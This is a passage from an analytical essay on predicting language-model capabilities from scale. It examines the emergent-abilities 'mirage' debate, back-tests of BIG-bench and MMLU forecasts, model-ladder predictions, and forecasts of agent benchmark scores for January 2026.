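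Taking logarithms of the accuracy formula gives −ln(accuracy) = *L* · (*N*/*c*)^*α*, the same kind of power law OpenAI had fitted to coding problems. If the assumptions hold, a forecaster can predict even exact-match accuracy, provided they can measure it while it is still tiny. Hu and colleagues set out to measure such tiny accuracies in October 2023.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3, whose arithmetic was the most prominent case of emergence and which outsiders could query. At the time, OpenAI offered it in four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers had these models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples before each question.

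Accuracy showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved gradually from the smallest model to the largest. After generating more test questions, they found that every model, including the smallest, had better accuracy than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as *p*^*L* implies.

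This is good evidence that the small GPT-3 models had some arithmetic skill that earlier tests had missed, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the largest model's score. Each curve has only four points, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the points look smooth when all four are on the graph, but they did not fit a curve to the three smaller models and extrapolate it to the fourth.

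Edit distance is also a slightly odd measure of arithmetic. The sum of 1,234 and 5,678 is 6,912. If each digit is a token, the answers 6,911 and 1,912 each contain one wrong token, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. The metric gives credit for each correct digit, and a model could get some digits right, such as the last one, long before it can carry. That partial credit is still useful to a forecaster, because a model that has learned to add last digits is closer to adding whole numbers than one that has learned nothing.

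### Thirty-nine metrics in BIG-bench

Several of the other models with claimed emergent abilities, such as PaLM and Chinchilla, were private, so the Stanford group could not collect new answers from them. It used the published results of BIG-bench instead, where each task has one or more metrics. Emergence should appear under many kinds of metrics if it comes from the combination of a task and a model family, but mostly under harsh metrics if it comes from the scoring.

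Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-bench's breakthroughness score to look for emergent abilities. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Because a high score only suggests emergence, they also checked Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities. Those abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of them. One was exact string match, which gives a point only if the output is identical to the target. The other was multiple choice grade, which gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

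The clustering is striking, but the comparison would be stronger if it accounted for how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues make a better point about chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few combinations will show a jump by luck alone. They put the number of combinations at about a million. Their own figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for the argument to hold.

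They then tested whether the same model family would lose its jumps under another metric. They used Google's LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-bench had made public, and picked tasks with a jump in multiple choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they replaced that grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so a lower score is better.

This is the weakest of their results. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that a model's Brier score can improve even if the model learns nothing about the questions. Suppose a test has four options, each right equally often. A model that always gives option A 100 percent has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Both are guessing, but the second gets a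 better score, because lower is better. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores better than the uniform guesser's as real performance.

By that standard, Du and colleagues find that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks. The finding assumes that the Stanford group divided the scores by the number of options, which Du and colleagues infer from how low some values are. If they are right, the smooth curve mostly shows small models becoming less overconfident. A forecaster could not have told from the curve whether the improvement would stop at the level of guessing or continue past it.

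### Jumps made on purpose in vision models

In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergent abilities in models that process images by scoring several of these models more strictly. As far as they knew, researchers had not seen sudden jumps in such models before.

The researchers trained a family of small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply, much like BIG-bench's published result on the periodic table. They also trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but an ability seemed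 to emerge when a model had to classify three characters in a row correctly to get any credit. A third family, which read handwritten digits, behaved the same way, especially when the researchers plotted only a few model sizes.

These experiments show that a harsh metric alone can make smooth progress look like a jump, but they can't establish that the published jumps arose this way, because a real jump and one produced by the metric can look the same on a graph.

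### What the authors claimed and what people heard

The paper claims less than its title suggests. Its limitations section says that nothing in the paper should be taken as a claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Its message is that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". It also allows that other explanations could hold alongside its own, such as a scaling law with a real break, or models that learn skills in discrete units.

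Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a news article published on 8 May 2023, ten days after the preprint appeared, made bolder claims than the paper. It begins with an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of models' unpredictable "emergent capabilities". It then suggests that the new paper can perhaps resolve this concern. Under a heading stating that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be foreseeable, Schaeffer says that AGI may have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

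The idea spread with the paper's reputation. It was one of two outstanding main-track papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (The Decoder, *NeurIPS 2023*, 2023), which received 13,300 submissions (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023). *Nature* covered the work online that December and in print in January, in Hutson's *Will superintelligent AI sneak up on us?* (2024), with a headline that added that a new study "offers reassurance". Hutson wrote that improvements in models like ChatGPT are more predictable than they seem. *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, also cites the paper. Its author compares AI to his small children, who cannot yet trick him, and is sure that people would see trouble coming "from far away" and have plenty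 of time to stop it.

None of this follows from the experiments. A five-digit sum has a known right answer and a clear way to give partial credit, but there is no agreed test for AGI, let alone a way to score systems that are partway there. The experiments also plot scores against model size, not time, so they don't show how much warning anyone would get. The paper does support the more modest hope that, for some abilities, smaller models give a signal that researchers have been discarding.

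### Whether partial credit is any use

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps disappear under softer metrics but argues that they still matter. His example is asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and Wei argues that giving 37 more credit than −2.591 would be arbitrary and wouldn't show whether the model can add. Quanta Magazine's early 2024 report on the debate, *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, uses nearly the same example to support the Stanford view, on which 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

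I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions here.

Someone using a model for arithmetic needs exact answers, but someone forecasting what next year's model will do needs a measurement that starts changing early, even if it is an arbitrary measure of quality. Wei more or less granted this, writing that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let people predict the metric they care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The loss curves in his own 2022 paper had not made such predictions possible.

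Wei then describes an experiment that might settle the matter. It would use small models to predict a large model's loss on a task, then convert that loss into an exact-match score. Meta did roughly this for Llama 3 a year later and got a good result on one benchmark. OpenAI's coding forecast was arguably a partial answer already, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Wei's demand was fair, and developers have since partly met it for some short, well-understood tasks.

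The Stanford paper does not meet that standard. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Koyejo says in the same article that the transition is much more predictable than people think. The rescoring of GPT-3 does not settle the disagreement, because it was done after the results were known.

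Long tasks raise a harder problem. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist and co-author of earlier work on hidden progress in neural networks, discusses it in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory. He imagines an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period. This is also the Stanford argument. But Barak does not conclude that all emergence is a mirage, because many real tasks, particularly those that involve reasoning, require a long series of steps, and a model that fails at one may never recover.

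Under the formula *p*^*L*, success on a long task rises steeply as per-step accuracy improves. If a task has 100 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. This jump comes from the metric in the sense that Schaeffer and colleagues intend, but the metric here is whether the job gets done, so the jump matters to a defender if the job is breaking into a computer network.

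A forecaster could still predict it by measuring the success rate per step. Barak replies that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anything has solved it. So even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot. This seems to me the most serious objection to the reassuring reading of the paper, because it holds even if the paper's mathematics is entirely correct.

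Wei also answers two objections to how people draw the graphs. Some critics said that emergence appears only because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. He redrew one of his plots with an ordinary axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Others said that any curve would look smooth with enough model sizes on it, since a model with 1,000,001 parameters will hardly be better than one with 1,000,000. He concedes this in theory, but replies that the flat part of the curve stays flat however many models one adds, and that extrapolating a flat line does not predict a rise.

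### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

The Stanford explanation holds only if the underlying quantity improves smoothly, and on some tasks it doesn't. Wei reproduces a BIG-bench task in which models transliterate text into the phonetic alphabet, and the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On other tasks he plots several metrics that give partial credit, and all rise sharply at the same scale. He also cites Hindsight Neglect, and doubts that a different metric would make its U-shaped curve smooth. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic similarly told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics.

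The most systematic evidence comes from Du and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. They suspected that scores should not be plotted against model size, because a small model trained on a lot of good data can beat a larger one. So they trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted the models' scores on 12 benchmarks against their loss.

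Models with the same loss got the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

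Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, and the turning point remained. Before that point, the Brier score improved only to 0.75, which is what uniform guessing gets. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain the flat stretch either, because a reading test with a similar format improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks that improved late did so because they are harder.

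They checked continuous metrics only on the two exam benchmarks, so the scoring may still explain the flat stretch on GSM8K, where a model must work through several steps to reach an exact number. The evidence for a common threshold also comes from their own models. They examined two public families, Pythia and LLaMA, but the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released the intermediate versions of LLaMA needed for the test.

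For forecasting, the finding is mixed news. Loss is predictable, so a developer who knows the threshold can work out how large a model has to be to cross it. Du and colleagues give the formula for a fixed amount of training data:

*N* ≥ *N*₀ · (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*)

Here *η* is the threshold, *L*∞ is the irreducible loss, and *N*₀ and *α* (now positive) are fitted constants. The answer can be sensitive to small errors. Suppose *η* − *L*∞ is 0.5 and *α* is 0.1. If the true threshold is 0.05 lower, the model has to be 2.9 times as large.

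The bigger difficulty is finding the threshold. Du and colleagues found theirs by training models past it. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion, on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four late benchmarks. Somebody with only those models could have forecast the loss very accurately, but would have had no indication from these scores that a loss of 2.2 was special. That threshold also does not carry over to other developers' models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues do not promise further turning points at larger scales.

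### The Stanford group's own revision

In 2024 Schaeffer and Koyejo returned to the question with a larger group, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely scores on individual questions tracked training compute at each stage of the calculation, from the loss on the right answer to the final accuracy.

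On ARC Challenge, the set of school science questions that Meta later used for its forecast, the correlation between compute and the loss on the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Considering only the listed options and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 reduced that share to 40 percent. Converting to a Brier score changed little, and converting to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

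The wrong options make multiple-choice accuracy hard to forecast. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them, it answers incorrectly. So forecasting the right option's probability isn't enough to forecast accuracy. The group found that for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over many questions.

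The 2023 paper had presented the Brier score as a metric that restores smooth, predictable progress, but the later paper concludes that continuous metrics such as the Brier score are not enough to recover predictability. It agrees with Du and colleagues on the mechanism, as they had objected that the probabilities of right and wrong options can rise together for much of training and separate only late. The 2023 claim still holds for tasks with a single written answer, such as sums, where there are no listed alternatives to affect the score. The group thinks that forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question might solve the problem, but leaves open whether anyone can do this accurately.

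### Where the question stood by 2026

Later work has mostly concluded that scoring explains some jumps but not others. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues for judging each case separately, according to the task and how the model learned it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reaches a similar conclusion, noting that researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples.

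Much of the newer evidence comes from tracking a single model during training. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, a small model's output changes abruptly from random fragments to coherent words. The change is visible on a linear axis of training steps, which answers the complaint about logarithmic axes. The result is less relevant to the 2023 dispute, which was about comparing finished models of different sizes, and learning to form words is very different from the abilities that people want to be warned about.

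In a more relevant experiment, described by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and tested how much models learned from the biographies. They found one sharp transition as models grew and another as the share of biographies in the mixture rose. Both appeared in the loss on held-out text, a continuous metric that the Stanford derivation assumes to be smooth. Berti and colleagues conclude that sharp transitions do not depend on a metric with a threshold. The biographies were artificial and unusually dense with facts, though, so the experiment shows that such transitions can happen but not how common they are in ordinary training.

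*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which borrows its concepts from the study of complex systems, argues that an accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, cannot show that an ability is emergent. Researchers would have to find a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. That may be the right standard for understanding these models, but a forecaster only needs to know whether measurements on today's models can be used to predict what the next one can do.

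The ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from a Stanford discussion of the paper, raises two doubts that have grown since 2023. The first is whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of the probability of single tokens. The second concerns the scaling law that the derivation assumes. The slides put a question mark beside reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after the main training run.

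*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, draws on the debate to list checks that researchers should run before calling an ability emergent. They should replace exact match with a continuous score where they can, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look inside the model for something that changes before the visible jump. A jump that passes all of these checks is probably real. But researchers can run every check after the large model exists, whereas a forecaster has to make a numerical prediction before then.

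## May and June 2023: back-tests of benchmark forecasts

The Stanford group rescored existing results, so its paper did not show how far off an advance prediction would have been. Two studies published over the next six weeks measured that error with back-tests on past benchmark scores. A team at the University of Southern California did this for BIG-bench in May, and Epoch AI did it for BIG-bench and MMLU in June.

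### Filling gaps in the BIG-bench record

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families: GPT-3, Gopher, PaLM and three closely related series from Google. Each record lists the model's family and size, the task, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and the score. They tried to predict the score from the rest of the record, for instance how well the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 does at elementary mathematics after seeing one solved example.

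The researchers did not assume any particular curve. They trained several kinds of statistical model on part of the records and tested them on the remainder. A small neural network did best overall. They judged it mainly by R², which compares its squared errors with those of somebody who gives the average score every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

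A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The table gives the results, with the typical error in percentage points (a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight).

| Results that the researchers hid | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all records | 0.95 | 5 points |
| Every result of a family on a task, for random pairs of family and task | 0.89 | 7 points |
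| A whole block of families and tasks together | 0.86 | 8 points |
| Every result of the largest GPT-3 | 0.70 | 13 points |
| Every result of the largest PaLM | 0.15 | 27 points |

The headline figure of 95 percent comes from the easiest test. When the hidden records are a random sample, the remaining records usually include the same model's score on the same task with a different number of examples, or the score of a slightly smaller model. Hiding a block of model families and tasks together removes these near-duplicates. The remaining records then include a family's scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the same task, but no scores for that family on that task. The predictor still explained 86 percent of the variation, so scores on different tasks and in different families have a lot in common.

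All of this is filling gaps in a table, which is much easier than forecasting beyond its range. In GPT-3's three-digit addition, for example, the scores of the smaller and larger models limit what the 13-billion-parameter model's score could be if it were hidden, but if the largest model's score is hidden, the remaining ones are compatible with almost anything from 8 percent upwards. Ye and colleagues say that their main experiments fill gaps, and they put the tests with the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models in an appendix.

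The PaLM result matters most to a forecaster. Guessing the largest PaLM's average score for every task would have given an error of about 29 points, so the predictor's error of 27 points was hardly an improvement. The predictor probably did better on the largest GPT-3 because the records still included bigger models from other families. For the largest PaLM, the data included no bigger model and only two smaller PaLM models to extrapolate from.

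When the researchers gave the predictor a tenth of the hidden PaLM results, its R² rose from 0.15 to 0.68. So a developer that has tested a new model on some tasks can estimate its results on the others reasonably well. They also found that eight well-chosen tasks were as informative about the rest of the benchmark as BIG-bench Hard, a standard selection of difficult tasks (24 in their version). Using fewer tasks saves money on testing, but the model must already exist.

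Emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than others in the random test, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.95. One of the most predictable tasks was arithmetic with modified rules, which BIG-bench had listed as a clear case of breakthrough. Ye and colleagues suggest that the predictor had learned of the jump from the records of other models, or of the same model with a different number of examples, which would make it easier to predict. The comparison also makes emergent tasks look a little more predictable than they are if their scores vary more, because the same R² then allows larger errors. Ye and colleagues warn against reading too much into R² when the groups differ in this way.

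Two other findings suggest that forecasts may be less reliable for frontier models. Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones, even when the researchers trained a separate predictor for each size group on the same number of records. In the cases they examined by hand, the predictor's common mistake was to overestimate performance, sometimes predicting an emergent ability that never appeared. Overestimating is safer than underestimating for an early warning, but people will start to ignore warnings from a method that often overestimates.

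The team also dropped every task on which all the models scored zero. This makes sense for explaining variation, since those tasks have none, but it removes some of the tasks on which a future model might have done surprisingly well. OpenAI had similarly left out the 15 hardest coding problems.

### Epoch's two steps

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) is entirely about extrapolation, which was a side experiment for Ye and colleagues. The researchers gathered scores for 36 model sizes in 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute, and then forecast scores in two steps.

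The first step turns a model's size and training data into an estimated loss. The usual formula is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *E* the irreducible loss, and the other letters constants that researchers fit. This puts models from different developers on one axis, even if some are small models with a lot of data and others are large models with little. Epoch AI expresses the loss as "scaled compute", the compute that a model with ideal proportions would have needed to reach it.

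Scaled compute can be much lower than the compute a developer actually used. For example, in the made-up law *L* = 1 + 0.5 · *N*^(−0.3) + 0.5 · *D*^(−0.3), units are chosen so that the ideal model for a certain amount of compute has *N* = 1 and *D* = 1. Training a model a tenth that size on ten times the data takes the same compute, because compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. Its loss is 2.25 instead of 2, and an ideally proportioned model would reach 2.25 with 23 percent of the compute.

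The second step relates loss to the benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *x* is the logarithm of scaled compute, *k* sets how steep the curve is, and *x*₀ is the point where the score reaches 50 percent. The researchers kept the curves this simple because they had only tens of data points per task. To back-test the method, they left out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted the curve to the others and used it to predict the scores of the models they had left out.

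Forecasts of a benchmark's average score were off by 6 percentage points when extrapolated across a tenfold increase in training compute. That increase takes about 20 months if the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. The error grew gradually with larger increases in compute.

Whether 6 points is a small error depends on how steeply the score rises with compute. If a score gains 30 points with each tenfold increase in compute, an error of 6 points equals misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.6. If it gains only 10 points, the factor is about 4. The same error in points therefore makes a larger error in the predicted date of reaching a given score when the benchmark is improving slowly.

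### Single tasks, and tasks that have barely begun

Forecasts for individual BIG-bench tasks were less accurate than forecasts for the benchmark as a whole, though still much better than chance or predicting each task's past average. More than half the tasks had an error below 10 percent, but a minority had far larger errors. The overall score was easier to forecast because averaging over many tasks lets some of these errors cancel. But a safety team cannot tell in advance whether the ability it cares about will be among the accurately forecast ones.

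Epoch attributes earlier findings of unpredictability partly to the small number of models they covered. With more models plotted, much of the apparent disorder fits an ordinary S-curve. This is consistent with the Stanford group's complaint that large models were scarce. Epoch does not claim that adding models removes the problem, and some of the tasks it plots clearly depart from any S-curve.

Its main caveat is that prediction works only once some progress has begun. The table shows why, using an S-curve fitted through two invented scores, one at 10²² FLOP and one at 10²³, to calculate the compute at which the score reaches 50 percent.

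| Score at 10²² | Score at 10²³ | Compute at which the curve reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 1% | 3% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% | 35% | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| 20% | 36% | 5.1 × 10²³ |

On a test of 100 questions, scores of 2 and 3 percent differ by one right answer, which could easily be luck. That one answer changes the forecast by a factor of about 270 at the bottom of the curve, compared with a factor of 1.25 between 35 and 36 percent. Real fits use more than two models, but extra models help little if they all score close to zero.

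### The forecast for BIG-bench

Epoch also forecast the performance of models that did not yet exist. If trends persisted, BIG-bench performance could pass 80 percent, which Epoch treats as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. Epoch gave about a 90 percent chance of passing that level by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times the central estimate.

The forecast is about scaled compute, so knowing when a model first scored 80 percent would not settle whether it was right. Scaled compute can only be worked out from a model's size and the amount of its training data, and OpenAI had withheld both for GPT-4. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that by February 2025 even total training compute was no longer public for most frontier models.

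A model's score on BIG-bench Hard also depends on whether the tester lets it write out its reasoning. Ye and colleagues describe the benchmark as tasks that models could not solve directly but do better on with chain-of-thought prompting. If a model passed 80 percent with much less compute than Epoch expected, the reason might be better prompts or better data, neither of which appears in the curve. A score above 80 percent alone therefore can't confirm or refute the forecast, whatever its date. A fair test would use a model whose size and data are published, with the same kind of prompts as the models in the fit.

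### Why multiple-choice tests cause the largest errors

Multiple-choice tasks were prominent among Epoch's largest errors. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, published a year later by Schaeffer, Koyejo and others, gave the likely reason: whether a model picks the right option depends on the probabilities it assigns to specific wrong options, and these do not follow compute closely.

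The correlation with compute weakened at each successive stage of scoring in at least 82 percent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic. This held for all three measures of correlation. The models were all small, with at most 13 billion parameters, so the study shows where predictability is lost but not how much of it returns in a frontier model.

One response is to forecast the loss on a benchmark's right answers, instead of the loss on text in general, and then convert that forecast to accuracy. Meta did this for Llama 3, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, later tested the approach on eight benchmarks.

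### Model ladders

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to predict the scores of two models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of training data for each size. The whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two targets. The larger target used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run.

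The steps resemble Epoch's. The loss formula with *N* and *D* predicts a "task loss", the loss on the correct answers of one benchmark, and an S-curve converts it to accuracy. The difference is that the researchers trained every model themselves with the same design and the same mixture of data, which removes much of the variation between developers. For the S-curve, they could also use about 1,400 measurements from partly trained models. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, in percent:

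| Benchmark | Subject | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | Social common sense | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in a scene | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 77.2 | 87.2 |
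| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 52.7 | 63.8 |

Four of the eight forecasts were off by about 2 points or less. That is very good for 1 percent of the compute, and it shows that multiple-choice scores can sometimes be forecast within a single training recipe. Although the wrong options vary from question to question, the average score over thousands of questions followed the loss closely on these benchmarks.

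The two ARC forecasts were 10 and 11 points too low. Bhagia and colleagues trace this to errors in both steps, which added up. They predicted too high a loss, and then too low an accuracy for that loss. Late in training, accuracy also fluctuated more on these benchmarks from one version of the model to the next. The researchers had measured this fluctuation to predict which tasks would be hard to forecast, and it did so fairly well. A developer could measure it before relying on a forecast.

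Meta had forecast ARC-Challenge well for Llama 3 across a much larger gap in compute. But its largest small model used about five times as much compute as the ladder's largest model, and Meta used finished Llama 2 models to fit the upper part of its S-curve. Knowing the shape of the curve near the target may matter more than the size of the compute gap. A developer whose next model will be the best in the world has no finished models near the target to use in this way.

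Two choices in the set-up made the task easier. The team left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily. It also took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer to each question, whereas many other tests label the options A, B, C and D and ask for a letter. Bhagia and colleagues explain that models cannot answer in that format until they have several billion parameters. The ladder therefore forecasts how much a model knows, but not the size at which it becomes able to answer an ordinary multiple-choice test.

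Researchers disagree about whether the intermediate step helps. Bhagia and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly from size and data worked worse on the benchmarks they cared about most, including MMLU. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2026) found that fitting accuracy directly to compute extrapolates better, because errors in two steps compound. Errors compounded this way in the ARC forecasts. But Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to a training budget at most 6.7 times larger, a much shorter extrapolation than the ladder's, so the two results may not conflict.

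### Tasks without a usable trend

Each of these studies chose its benchmarks, so the results may not show how well a forecast would do on a task picked at random. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, addressed this by reusing the results of an earlier project that had trained many models and tested them on 46 tasks. It plotted the score on each task against loss and sorted the curves by shape. On 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, scores improved smoothly in a way that a simple formula could describe. On the other 28, scores fell, went up and down, jumped late, were too noisy to read or had no trend.

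Some of the 61 percent may still be possible to forecast. Lourie and colleagues count a task as predictable only if its scores form a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. That excludes tasks whose scores rise late in an S-shape, though Epoch's method might handle these once the rise had begun. A trend can also be missing because the models are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project whose models covered a narrow range of loss, but showed one in another project with a wider range.

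Their other finding, which is harder to explain away, is that changing the text on which researchers measure loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, and worse when they measured it on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose smoothly in one project and went up and down in another, though both trained models on the same text. The projects differed in details such as model design, question format and the number of answer options.

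A forecaster therefore has to establish the trend again for each new set-up. This is consistent with the ladder results, which came from a team that controlled every detail, and with OpenAI's success with its own models. An outsider who combines scores from several developers has much less reason for confidence. Lourie and colleagues add that they describe current practice, and that better methods may fix some of these failures. Hu, Lourie and Cho later tried one such method, a neural network, in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

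### A forecast for January 2026

All the benchmarks discussed so far consist of questions with short answers. By 2025 developers were selling agents, models that work through a longer task by running programs, editing files and reacting to the results. Pimpale and colleagues, at the research programme MATS and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to forecast agents' scores a year ahead.

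They first compared six methods in a back-test on 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks. Each method started from either training compute or release date, and predicted the benchmark score either directly or through one of two general measures of ability. The first measure was a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, an idea from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). The second was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

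| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance better than compute whenever the method used an intermediate measure. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because the date captures better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Forecasting by date also shows directly how much time is left, which is useful for early warning. However, it assumes that progress will continue at its past pace, so it cannot account for developers speeding up or slowing down. The forecast errors are also rough estimates, since only a few of the 38 models were the best of their time.

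For agents, the team used the release date and the Elo rating, because both are public for nearly all leading models. It made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation, meaning the effort that people put into prompts, tools and the surrounding software to get the best out of a model. The difference is large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with the team's own simple tools, but 62.2 percent with the best public set-up. These were the forecasts for January 2026:

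| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best public set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |

On the software benchmark, the gap between the columns is 33 points, more than three times the method's typical error in the back-test. A forecast of "what models can do" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the set-up. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the small gap on Cybench to how little work people had done on eliciting performance there. If they are right, the 66 percent forecast depended partly on that neglect continuing, and it would have been too low once somebody made a serious effort.

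The forecasts in the two columns have to be judged separately. The 54 percent applies only to the team's plain tools, with at most 50 messages per problem, so nobody can check it against the scores that developers announce. The 87 percent is a forecast of the best public result. In the timeline in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the last SWE-bench Verified entry before the target date is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and the next is GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so Opus 4.5 is the natural model for the comparison. The method's typical error is 9.5 points, so any score from about 78 to 96 percent would be an ordinary result. Because that range is wide, a score within it would be fairly weak evidence for the method. The true margin may be wider still, because the team had measured its error on question-and-answer tests and not on agents.

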